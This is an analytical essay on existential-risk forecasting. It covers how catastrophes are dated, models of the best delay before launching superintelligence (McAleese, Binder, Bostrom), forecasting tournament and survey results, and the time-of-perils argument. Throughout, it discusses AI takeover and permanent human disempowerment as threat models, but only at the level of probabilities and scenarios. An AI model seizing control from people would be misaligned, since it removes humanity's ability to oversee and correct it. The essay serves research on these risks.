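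The contributor who added a delay had doubts about the result, which made the 2030s seven times as dangerous as the 2090s. It felt wrong to claim evidence strong enough for a difference that large. But the same doubt would apply to the 2190s and the 2290s, and a forecaster who acted on it every time would spread the risk over many centuries. The contributor did not resolve the problem.

The forecasts also weren't all about the same event. One contributor used questions on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, about catastrophes that kill more than 95% of people to estimate the chance that nobody survives. Another user pointed out that this was a forecast of extinction, not of existential catastrophe in general.

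### Point of no return or last death

Everyone in the thread also had to choose which moment to date. The contributor who halved an AGI timeline used the point of no return, as Ord does. Another expected that point to come soon after human-level AI, partly because people might lose control of the future to systems well short of superintelligence. Forecasts built on the Metaculus questions had to use the time of the deaths.

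Two people with the same beliefs about AI could publish figures that differ by a factor of almost four because one dates a catastrophe by the loss of control and the other by the last death. Suppose that in every catastrophe in the 2022 table, people lose control when AGI arrives and the last of them die ten years later. If we date catastrophes by loss of control, 20.85% of futures are lost before 2040. If we date them by the last death, the figure is 5.45%, because only catastrophes from AGI that arrived before 2030 count.

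The ten-year lag also means that people alive in 2040 could not conclude from their survival that they had kept control. Among futures in which people are still alive then, the lag raises the chance of later extinction from 37% to 48%, because in many of them extinction can no longer be prevented. If AI takes permanent control without killing everyone, the catastrophe cannot be dated by the last death.

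Both conventions assume that the catastrophe happens at a particular time. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a path to catastrophe for which the date is less clear. She calls an AI risk decisive if the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically a takeover by superintelligence. An AI risk is accumulative if smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. For example, AI-generated falsehoods might erode trust in elections while automated hacking makes banks and power grids unreliable and job losses turn people against their governments. A financial crash that society would once have survived could then cause it to collapse.

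For this kind of risk, the hazard starts low, well before AGI, and rises as society gets weaker, so its graph curves upwards instead of showing a single spike when AGI arrives. The arrival-times-risk formula leaves out collapses that happen before AGI or in futures where AGI never arrives. It would also be hard to attribute a collapse to one cause, since the final shock might have nothing to do with AI.

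Kasirzadeh contrasts her view with Ord's remark that an existential catastrophe is by nature a single decisive event. But Ord was describing the point at which humanity fails, and a slow decline can also have such a point, even if nobody notices it at the time. They disagree instead about whether the danger arrives suddenly. Kasirzadeh leaves the probabilities to other work, so her argument gives a reason to doubt the spike but no estimate of how much risk to move away from it. The collapse would also have to be permanent to count as existential, and that is much harder to bring about than a severe crisis.

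### What a year of delay is worth

A later arrival of superintelligence could lower the total risk if people use the extra time to learn how to align it. But it would also leave humanity exposed to other existential risks for longer, without an aligned superintelligence to help reduce them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the two effects.

McAleese began by asking how likely a catastrophe would be if somebody created superintelligence immediately. He thought the risk might be 90% or more with no alignment work. Ord had assumed a great deal of future work in his estimate of 10%, so McAleese put the figure for 2022 between the two, at 50%. He then guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. Progress would slow as the easy problems ran out, but the field would grow and its experiments would use systems more like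 superintelligence. He assumed that these effects would roughly cancel, so the risk would fall steadily and reach zero after about fifty years.

He weighed this against the yearly risk from all other causes. His rule was to delay superintelligence if another year lowers AI risk by more than it adds in other risks, and to speed it up if the reverse is true. On Ord's figures, state risks are about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the one percentage point gained.

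The exact break-even point is a little different. Write r for the risk if AI is launched now, d for the amount by which another year of work would lower it, and μ for the risk from everything else during that year. Assume that a successful launch ends the other risks. Launching now gives humanity a chance of 1 − r. Launching in a year gives it (1 − μ) × (1 − r + d), because it has to survive the year first. Waiting is better when

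d ÷ (1 − r + d) > μ

With r at 50% and d at one percentage point, the left side is 1.96%. Waiting therefore improves the chance of survival as long as the other risks are below about 2% a year, twice the limit under McAleese's rule. McAleese's rule is too strict because it also counts other catastrophes in futures that AI would have ruined anyway. Binder (2021) had already derived the general condition in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which is that the best time to launch is when the relative gain in the chance of success has fallen to the background rate of extinction.

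McAleese's largest non-AI risks are also transitions, from technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology. He combined three rows of Ord's table (engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other anthropogenic risks) into a risk of about 8% a century. He noted that this is close to Ord's 10% for AI, and concluded that speeding up AI might be safer if the combined risk were higher than the AI risk, or rising. But his rule compares yearly changes, not totals. Spread evenly, all of Ord's non-AI risks come to about 0.09% a year, less than a twentieth of the break-even rate. The table applies that rate to McAleese's model.

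| Years of delay | AI risk at launch | Other risk met while waiting | Chance of getting through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.9% | 59% |
| 25 | 25% | 2.3% | 73% |
| 50 | 0% | 4.5% | 96% |
| 100 | 0% | 8.7% | 91% |

Someone who accepts McAleese's AI numbers would have to put the other risks above 2% a year to prefer an immediate launch. At that rate, humanity would have a 13% chance of surviving a century. It is easier to doubt that a year of delay lowers AI risk by a full percentage point. If AI risk is 50% and the other risks are at Ord's level, launching now and waiting a year are equally risky when the delay lowers AI risk by about 0.05 percentage points.

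McAleese had little evidence for the figure of one point a year. He noted that it implies solving the alignment problem in fifty years, but that only restates the guess. The 2022 answer to Lifland suggests slower progress, with the risk falling from 60% for AGI in the late 2020s to 50% for AGI in 2040–2060, or a little under half a point a year. Even that comparison doesn't account for why AGI might come late. It might be hard to build, or governments might hold it back, and the risk could be very different in the two cases.

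The result also depends on the assumption that AI risk falls in a straight line. Suppose instead that each year it falls by 2% of what remains, so that it still drops by one percentage point in the first year but by less in later years. The best time to launch is then about 120 years away, when AI risk has fallen to 4.4%, and the chance of surviving both dangers is 86%. Diminishing returns here lower the chance of survival and lengthen the best delay. In Binder's version of the model, AI risk falls by a fixed fraction δ each year, and the largest AI risk worth accepting is μ ÷ (μ + δ), where μ is the annual background risk. If AI risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the largest acceptable AI risk is about 1%.

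Binder also pointed out whoever controls the launch may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would accept an AI risk of about 9%. Spreading a safety technique could then do harm if it made AI safe enough for such a government to launch but still too risky for everyone else. This would happen only if the government would otherwise have waited until the risk was even lower. If it was going to launch at 9% anyway, a technique that lowers the risk to 5% helps everybody.

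Delay could also raise AI risk directly. McAleese worried that computers would keep getting cheaper during the wait, so that many more groups could eventually build superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. War between great powers could ruin the cooperation that a safe launch needs. If such effects outweigh the benefit of a year's research, d is negative and waiting is a mistake even if there are no other risks.

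The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from the other new technologies if it came first, so McAleese considered speeding up its development. Suppose AI risk would be 40% if AI came last, after humanity had faced an 8% risk from the other technologies. Developing AI first would then be worthwhile only if it raised AI risk by less than about five points, the equivalent of five years of alignment work in his model. He preferred to slow the other dangerous technologies and keep the extra time for alignment work.

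Slowing technology in general is a different policy. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up every sector at once usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and it gets rich sooner, which makes it willing to give up more for safety. They allow for exceptions when policy fails badly enough or when the acceleration itself adds to the risk. McAleese's AI risk looks like the second kind of exception, because a faster launch leaves less time for safety research.

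### Timing for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reached much shorter delays because he asked which launch date is best for people who already exist, leaving out future generations. Nearly all existing people will die within decades if nothing changes, and he supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. Launching now therefore gives them more expected years than never launching, as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97%.

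The break-even rule explains why the answers differ so much. An average of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5% a year, which in Bostrom's problem replaces the 0.09% a year from other existential risks. In McAleese's model, the gain from waiting starts at 1.96%, which is more than twenty times the other existential risks but less than the 2.5% death rate. The same beliefs about AI therefore support a fifty-year delay if the goal is humanity's survival, and an immediate launch if the goal is to benefit people now alive.

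When Bostrom let the risk fall with safety work, the best delay was usually under ten years. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of safety progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. He also expected progress to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. In his model, progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months after AGI arrives, fast for about a year, back at the old pace for several years, and very slow after that. The best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. If this pattern is right, a year's delay after AGI exists could be worth far more than a year's delay now. McAleese's straight line can't represent that difference.

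Bostrom then replaced the fixed date with a policy for deciding when to launch based on test results. The decision-maker does not know at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. These tests are crude, but they separate terrible systems from passable ones, and the best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait after repeated failures. Bostrom notes that this only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

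He did not draw a policy recommendation from the models. A pause could come too early and discredit later ones, push development into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up and cause a sudden leap afterwards. His results also depend on death rates staying near their present level before the launch. If medicine were about to slow ageing by 90% without AGI, he thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom, who at 58 is one of the existing people in question, called the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances.

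Bostrom had also meant to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he explained that he had left this analysis out to keep the paper from getting longer and might never do it. The short delays in his paper therefore don't contradict McAleese's long ones.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI, has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, ten more years of Ord's non-AI risks would eliminate about 0.9% of humanity's good futures. If the AI risk starts at 50%, the delay would have to lower it by about half a percentage point to make up for that loss, after subtracting any new danger the pause creates.

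## What forecasters say by cause and by date

Ord divided his total by cause, and the answer to Lifland's question divided the risk from AI by date. We can see how AI's share of the risk changes over time only if the same people estimate the risk from several causes by several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute made the fullest attempt in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran in 2022 and reported on in 2023.

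### The tournament

The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people who did very well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on nuclear weapons, 12 on biological risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general.

They estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the chance of extinction, which the institute defined as a fall in the population below 5,000. The first definition includes disasters from which humanity might recover completely, and neither includes a permanent AI takeover in which nobody dies.

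From June to October 2022, the forecasters went through four stages, revising their estimates as they argued with teammates and later with the other group. Nobody can wait until 2100 to find out who was right, so for dates after 2030 the institute rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good written explanations. These were the final median estimates for a global catastrophe:

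| Cause | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | Superforecasters | – | – | 1.8% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

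The pathogen estimate covers only 2100 and comes from a separate survey after the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers kept pathogens out of the main event because discussing them in detail might have spread dangerous information. Both groups considered biological risk the smallest of the three human-made dangers, whereas Ord rated engineered pandemics more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war.

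The estimates for extinction are much lower:

| Cause | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

AI's share of the risk grows with time in both tables. Based on the superforecasters' medians, AI accounts for about 1% of the risk of a global catastrophe by 2030, 19% by 2050 and 24% by 2100, while the nuclear share falls from 59% to 44% between the first and last dates. AI's share of extinction risk rises from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2050 and 38% by 2100.

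The experts' forecasts shift towards AI sooner. The AI experts' estimate for a global catastrophe caused by AI is about a third of the nuclear experts' estimate for one caused by nuclear weapons by 2030, but one and a half times as large by 2050 and by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the experts' median for a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 20%. The AI experts' 12% for AI would be 60% of that, although the two estimates come from different groups.

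Shares calculated from medians are approximate, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. The superforecasters' extinction estimates for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes sum to 0.47% by 2100, less than half of their 1% total. They may have counted other causes in the total, or the gap may come from taking medians of very scattered answers.

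The tables also imply a risk for each period. The AI experts put the risk of a global catastrophe from AI at 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. If nothing has happened by 2030, the chance that it happens in the next two decades is (5 − 0.35) ÷ 99.65, or 4.7%, which is about 2.4% a decade. The same calculation gives these rates for the other rows, counting from the start of 2023:

| Risk of a global catastrophe per decade | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
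|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.36% | 0.28% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.44% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.62% | 0.67% | 0.45% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

The nuclear rates barely change, as expected of a state risk. Some teams argued about whether the war in Ukraine and US-China tension made the years to 2024 unusually dangerous, but any effect on the medians was small. The AI rates look like those of a transition with an uncertain date. They rise after 2030, about fivefold for the experts and nearly thirtyfold for the superforecasters, and both groups' rates fall after 2050.

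### Why the superforecasters' AI estimates were low

Forecasters may give a low estimate of AI risk because they expect AGI to arrive late or because they expect it to be safe. A follow-up survey helps to separate these reasons. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered it, the median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 had been 0.225%. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that their median rose to 1% when they had to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. AGI here meant cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

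If all the AI risk before 2100 came from AGI that arrives by 2070, these figures would imply that the superforecasters put the chance of such an arrival at about 22%, and the AI experts at about 33%. Ord put the chance of arrival at 50% and the risk afterwards at 20%. The superforecasters were lower by a factor of about two on arrival and about twenty on the risk afterwards. Part of the second difference exists because Ord counted permanent loss of control, while the superforecasters were estimating extinction.

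However, the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of human extinction given AGI without saying that AI had to be the cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1%. If they read the follow-up question literally, their answers may show little or no extra danger from AGI.

In their written explanations, many forecasters argued that extinction was very unlikely because killing everyone would be extremely difficult and an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that it could use engineered pathogens, attack supply chains or take resources that people need to live. The forecasters also disagreed about whether nuclear war, which would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, could kill everyone. Much of that disagreement was over nuclear winter, which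 may be why the nuclear experts' median forecast was only twice the superforecasters' for a global catastrophe but seven times as high for extinction.

The same forecasters might have given a much higher figure for existential catastrophe from AI, because that includes a permanent loss of control in which people survive, and remote islands offer no protection against it.

Both groups, even the superforecasters, gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. In the final survey, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they had to divide $50 billion as if nothing were already being spent on the risks.

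### Who took part

The institute recruited its experts through universities, laboratories, blogs, Twitter and organisations that work on existential risk, and chose the most qualified of several hundred volunteers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider existential risk a leading priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Critics argue that a sample like this overstates how worried specialists are. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one commenter suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

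The superforecasters' answers also attracted criticism, some of it from participants. One participant recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Another thought many superforecasters had dismissed recent progress in AI as the latest round of hype without looking at it closely.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, despite months of argument, neither group materially changed the other's views. The format may be partly to blame. The tournament had 59 questions, and one participant complained that discussion was spread too thinly to settle the few that mattered most, such as how quickly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

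The reciprocal scores are only weak evidence for the lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, but that group of experts had only five members. The superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts together, so they may have been good at guessing one another's opinions without being better judges of the risk. Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose estimates are better either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that it was uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk.

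### Newer estimates

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts don't reflect anything learned since. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

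In the tournament, the median forecast for extinction from any cause was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The difference between that 6% and the 25% figure doesn't show that expert opinion rose, because different people were asked about a different outcome. One summit respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently, and at least one excluded futures in which human preferences still have a major influence.

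The summit's sample was even more selective than the tournament's, because people who think existential risk is negligible rarely become leaders in the effort to reduce it. A commenter on the results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, which he guessed represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. One of the organisers agreed, but said that the group's members still disagreed widely. The results are useful evidence of what this community believes, but they provide little evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

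The research group AI Impacts has surveyed a much broader group of researchers who publish on machine learning. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median was again 5% in late 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Both figures are conditional on the technology arriving, so they correspond to Ord's 20%, not his 10%.

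Selection bias is still a problem with the larger survey. Only 17% of those invited in 2022 responded, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. Respondents also had to divide 100% among several outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which makes a probability like one in a million awkward to enter. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is very unlikely may round up to 1% or down to zero.

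The institute later worked with the Open Nuclear Network, a nonprofit, on *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, in which 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts put it at 5% and the superforecasters at 1%. The tournament's superforecasters had given 1.83% to a nuclear catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, by 2050. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the estimate for the smaller disaster should have been higher, unless the risk was much higher between 2045 and 2050. Different superforecasters took part, and opinions may have changed, but the comparison suggests that people don't adjust their estimates enough when the threshold changes.

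### How the question changes the answer

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from members of the public. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1-in-X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

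The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. titotal attributed the drop to anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay close to numbers a person has just seen or has in mind. Odds of "one in X" make people think of lotteries. Percentages may instead push estimates up, because in everyday life they nearly always fall between 1 and 100. A new experiment could test this by using the same examples, including common events such as coin tosses, in both formats.

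No one knows how strongly the same effect applies to experts. An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, expected it to be weaker in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed considered opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be much weaker and still be enormous. If changing the format lowered the AI experts' estimate by a factor of only 1,000, it would fall from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

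Earlier estimates may also have anchored the tournament's forecasts. Before forecasting extinction from AI, participants could read a list of seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, thought others had been reluctant to exceed Ord's 10% because they saw it as the highest respectable estimate. Such anchoring could have raised the estimates of sceptics and lowered those of the most worried.

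A similar problem arose in 2025, when the institute asked a panel of experts which of three scenarios would best match AI progress by the end of 2030. It first reported the results as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that the panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario. A panellist who was certain that 23% would choose rapid progress would give the same answer as one who thought that share only slightly more likely than not. The institute corrected its report. Anyone who had estimated the risk by 2030 by multiplying that 23% by the danger of rapid progress would have used a predicted vote share as a probability.

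### How much of the risk comes early

The tournament's median forecasts do not concentrate the risk from AI in the next few decades. The years from 2023 to 2050 make up 36% of the period to 2100, so if the danger were constant, about 36% of the risk would fall before 2050. Superforecasters put 34% of the risk of a global catastrophe from AI before 2050, and AI experts put 42%. For extinction by AI, the shares are 8% and 37%. Almost none of the risk falls before 2030.

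Those shares reflect when forecasters in 2022 expected advanced AI to arrive. Suppose two people agree that AGI is certain to arrive by 2100 and has a 10% chance of causing extinction soon after it does. If one thinks it has a 20% chance of arriving in time to cause extinction by 2030, and the other thinks 0.02%, their estimates of the risk by 2030 are 2% and 0.002%, though both put the risk by 2100 at 10%.

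Forecasts for near dates probably vary so much because forecasters disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. In titotal's analysis of the individual answers, the AI experts' estimates of extinction by AI before 2030 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. For 2100, apart from two outliers, they ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The middle half of the superforecasters' estimates also spanned more orders of magnitude for 2030 than for 2100, especially for AI. The general public's estimates, however, had a similar spread at every date.

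The groups' medians follow the same pattern. The AI experts' median for extinction by AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from 0.02 by 2030 to 2.6 by 2100. The ratios determine what fraction of the century's risk falls before 2030, though someone deciding how much to spend on a danger over the next few years may care little whether its probability is one in a billion or one in a million.

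Disagreement within a group can exceed the difference between groups. On extinction by AI before 2100, the highest superforecaster's estimate was 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero. Among experts and superforecasters combined, again excluding zeros, the lowest 5% of estimates were below about one in a million and the highest 5% were above 37%. Because the answers vary so widely, the choice between mean and median matters a great deal. A single superforecaster out of 88 who answered 20% would add 0.23 percentage points to the group's mean, more than half of its 0.38% median, but would hardly change the median.

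Medians can also misrepresent when individual forecasters expect the danger. Imagine three people who give 0.1%, 1% and 2% for catastrophe by 2050, and 10%, 1% and 2% for catastrophe by 2100. The medians are 1% and 2%, which suggests that half of the risk comes before 2050. But two of the three place all of the risk before 2050, and the other places almost all of it after. The tournament's individual answers are public, so an analyst could calculate what share of the risk each person places before 2050 and compare the results. That would describe the forecasters' beliefs more accurately, though it would not show whose timing was right.

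The newer surveys can't provide an updated share, because the summit's organisers asked about only one date and the AI Impacts question had no deadline. Summit attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in their answers. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. If most of their 25% is risk from AI around the time AGI arrives, much of it must fall before 2050. But someone who expects humans to lose control gradually after AGI could give the same 25% and place most of it after 2050.

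## Whether the danger ends once advanced AI is safe

Most of the forecasts above stop at 2100. Many people who think this century is dangerous expect later ones to be much safer, because they think that advanced AI, once it is safe, could remove most other dangers too. This is the AI version of the time-of-perils hypothesis, and it has four premises:

- Existential risk is high now.
- Most of the risk comes from AI, or from dangers that safe AI could prevent.
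- People can learn to align AI and govern it before a catastrophe happens.
- Once they have, existential risk falls close to zero and stays there.

The idea predates worries about AI. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined species on many planets discovering science, quickly gaining the power to destroy themselves, and then either limiting what their members may do or perishing. The philosopher Derek Parfit stressed what such a period would mean for anyone who cares about the distant future, and Ord later made it central to *The Precipice*. Sagan and Ord both hoped that humanity would escape by becoming wiser. In the AI version, machines would do much to reduce the risk. The EA Forum's *time of perils* entry lists the researcher Carl Shulman's reasons for expecting risk to approach zero, including that aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI and that AI police could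 enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

### What one safe century is worth

If risk never falls, preventing a catastrophe this century only buys humanity a little time. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, showed this with a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, that the risk of extinction is r in every century, and that nothing valuable happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

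v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of extinction this century falls by f × r. Each time they prevent extinction, they save this century, worth v, and the expected future after it, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. Together these are worth v ÷ r, so the expected gain is

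f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth the same whether r is high or low. When r is high, halving it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but each success preserves a shorter future because another catastrophe is probably coming. Eliminating this century's risk gains v, the value of one century, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%. If people can remove only a fixed number of percentage points, the work is less valuable when the risk is higher. Removing one point gains 0.5v when the risk is 2% a century, but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

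Thorstad tried changing the model in ways that might increase the gain. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk still gains only 0.5v. If the value grows with the square of that number, the cut gains 4.5v. Even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century gains only 0.56v when each century is worth the same.

The result is very different if risk falls after this century. Suppose that the risk is r this century and q in every later one. Preventing extinction now saves a future worth v ÷ q, so the gain becomes

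f × r × v ÷ q

With r at 20% and f at 1, the gain is 20v if later risk is 1% a century and 200v if it is 0.1%. The gain rises with the risk this century and falls with the risk in later ones. Someone who thinks every century is dangerous should therefore value this century's safety work much less than someone who thinks only this century is dangerous.

The gain also shrinks if the dangerous period lasts for more than a century, because humanity then has to survive the rest of it to benefit. If it lasts N centuries, Thorstad's formula gives a gain of

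f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q) ÷ q

The table shows what people gain by eliminating this century's risk if risk is 20% a century for as long as the danger lasts.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20v | 16v | 8.8v | 3.6v | 1.3v |
| 0.1% | 200v | 160v | 83v | 28v | 3.9v |
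| 0.01% | 2,000v | 1,600v | 820v | 269v | 30v |

The gain in the lower two rows falls by about six-sevenths if alignment and governance take ten centuries to mature instead of one. The time-of-perils argument therefore depends on the danger ending soon, not just eventually.

### Reasons to doubt that risk will fall

Thorstad accepted for the sake of argument that risk is high now, and asked why anyone should expect it to fall. People who think risk is high usually blame new technology, which has given humanity new ways to destroy itself. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so by the same reasoning, risk should rise.

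He thought Sagan and Ord had said too little about how wisdom would reduce risk enough. Suppose nations united and each government began to care about everyone on Earth instead of only its own citizens. The largest countries already contain more than a twentieth of the world's population, so their governments would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. But reducing risk from 20% to 0.1% a century means making it 200 times smaller, and a government that cares twenty times as much won't necessarily make the world even twenty times safer.

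Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord and others think those risks are tiny. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars would be harder to destroy all at once, but Thorstad expects that establishing them will take many millennia.

His 2022 paper did not assess the AI route. In a footnote, he mentioned that AI might put civilisation under a single entity capable of managing existential risks, but said the questions this raised were too difficult to cover in the paper. He is sceptical of the singularity, a hypothetical period in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace, as the title of Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* indicates. Without a singularity, a single safe system is less likely to get far enough ahead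 of its rivals to police them, although many safe systems might police them together.

A report by David Bernard for the research group Rethink Priorities examines the AI route in more detail, dividing the argument into 18 premises. Five of these concern what happens after people build aligned AI. The AI must prevent misaligned AI, stay aligned indefinitely, and be capable of solving the other existential risks. Bad actors must never control it, and there must be no unforeseen fatal danger. If each of these premises independently had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be 24%. At 90% each, it would be 59%.

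Multiplying like this can make an argument look weaker than it is. Bernard warned that the premises are correlated and that some may not be necessary. For instance, an AI system that could stop engineered pandemics would probably also be good at detecting a dangerous rival. Most of the other premises are about how high the risk is now, the quality of future lives and the ethics of valuing them. Someone could reject the ethical premises and still expect the danger to end.

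Existential risk would have to fall very far for humanity to last as long as some people hope. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considered a scenario of Bostrom's in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. If the risk is the same every century, it must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. That level of risk is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for the next hundred years.

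Later risk can also change practical decisions. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved by a $250 billion programme that would cut biological risk by 1%, assuming that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. Their most favourable estimate was 12.5 cents. When Thorstad added a total existential risk of 20% in every century, the cost rose to $50, or 400 times as much.

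### Averaging over uncertain hazard rates

Assuming that the risk per century stays constant implies extreme confidence about the distant future, so it is not a neutral assumption. At 20% a century, humanity's chance of surviving for a million years, a typical lifespan for a mammal species, is about one in 10⁹⁶⁹. Even at 0.1% a century, the chance is only one in 22,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

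Someone who is unsure about later risk should work out the value of safety at each possible risk and then average the values. Averaging the risks first gives the wrong answer. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that risk stays at 20% a century for ever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century. Eliminating this century's risk gains v in the first case and 200v in the second, so the expected gain is

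0.9 × v + 0.1 × 200v = 20.9v

Putting her average later risk of 18% into the two-stage formula would give only 1.1v. The unlikely low-risk case dominates because it contains almost all of the expected future.

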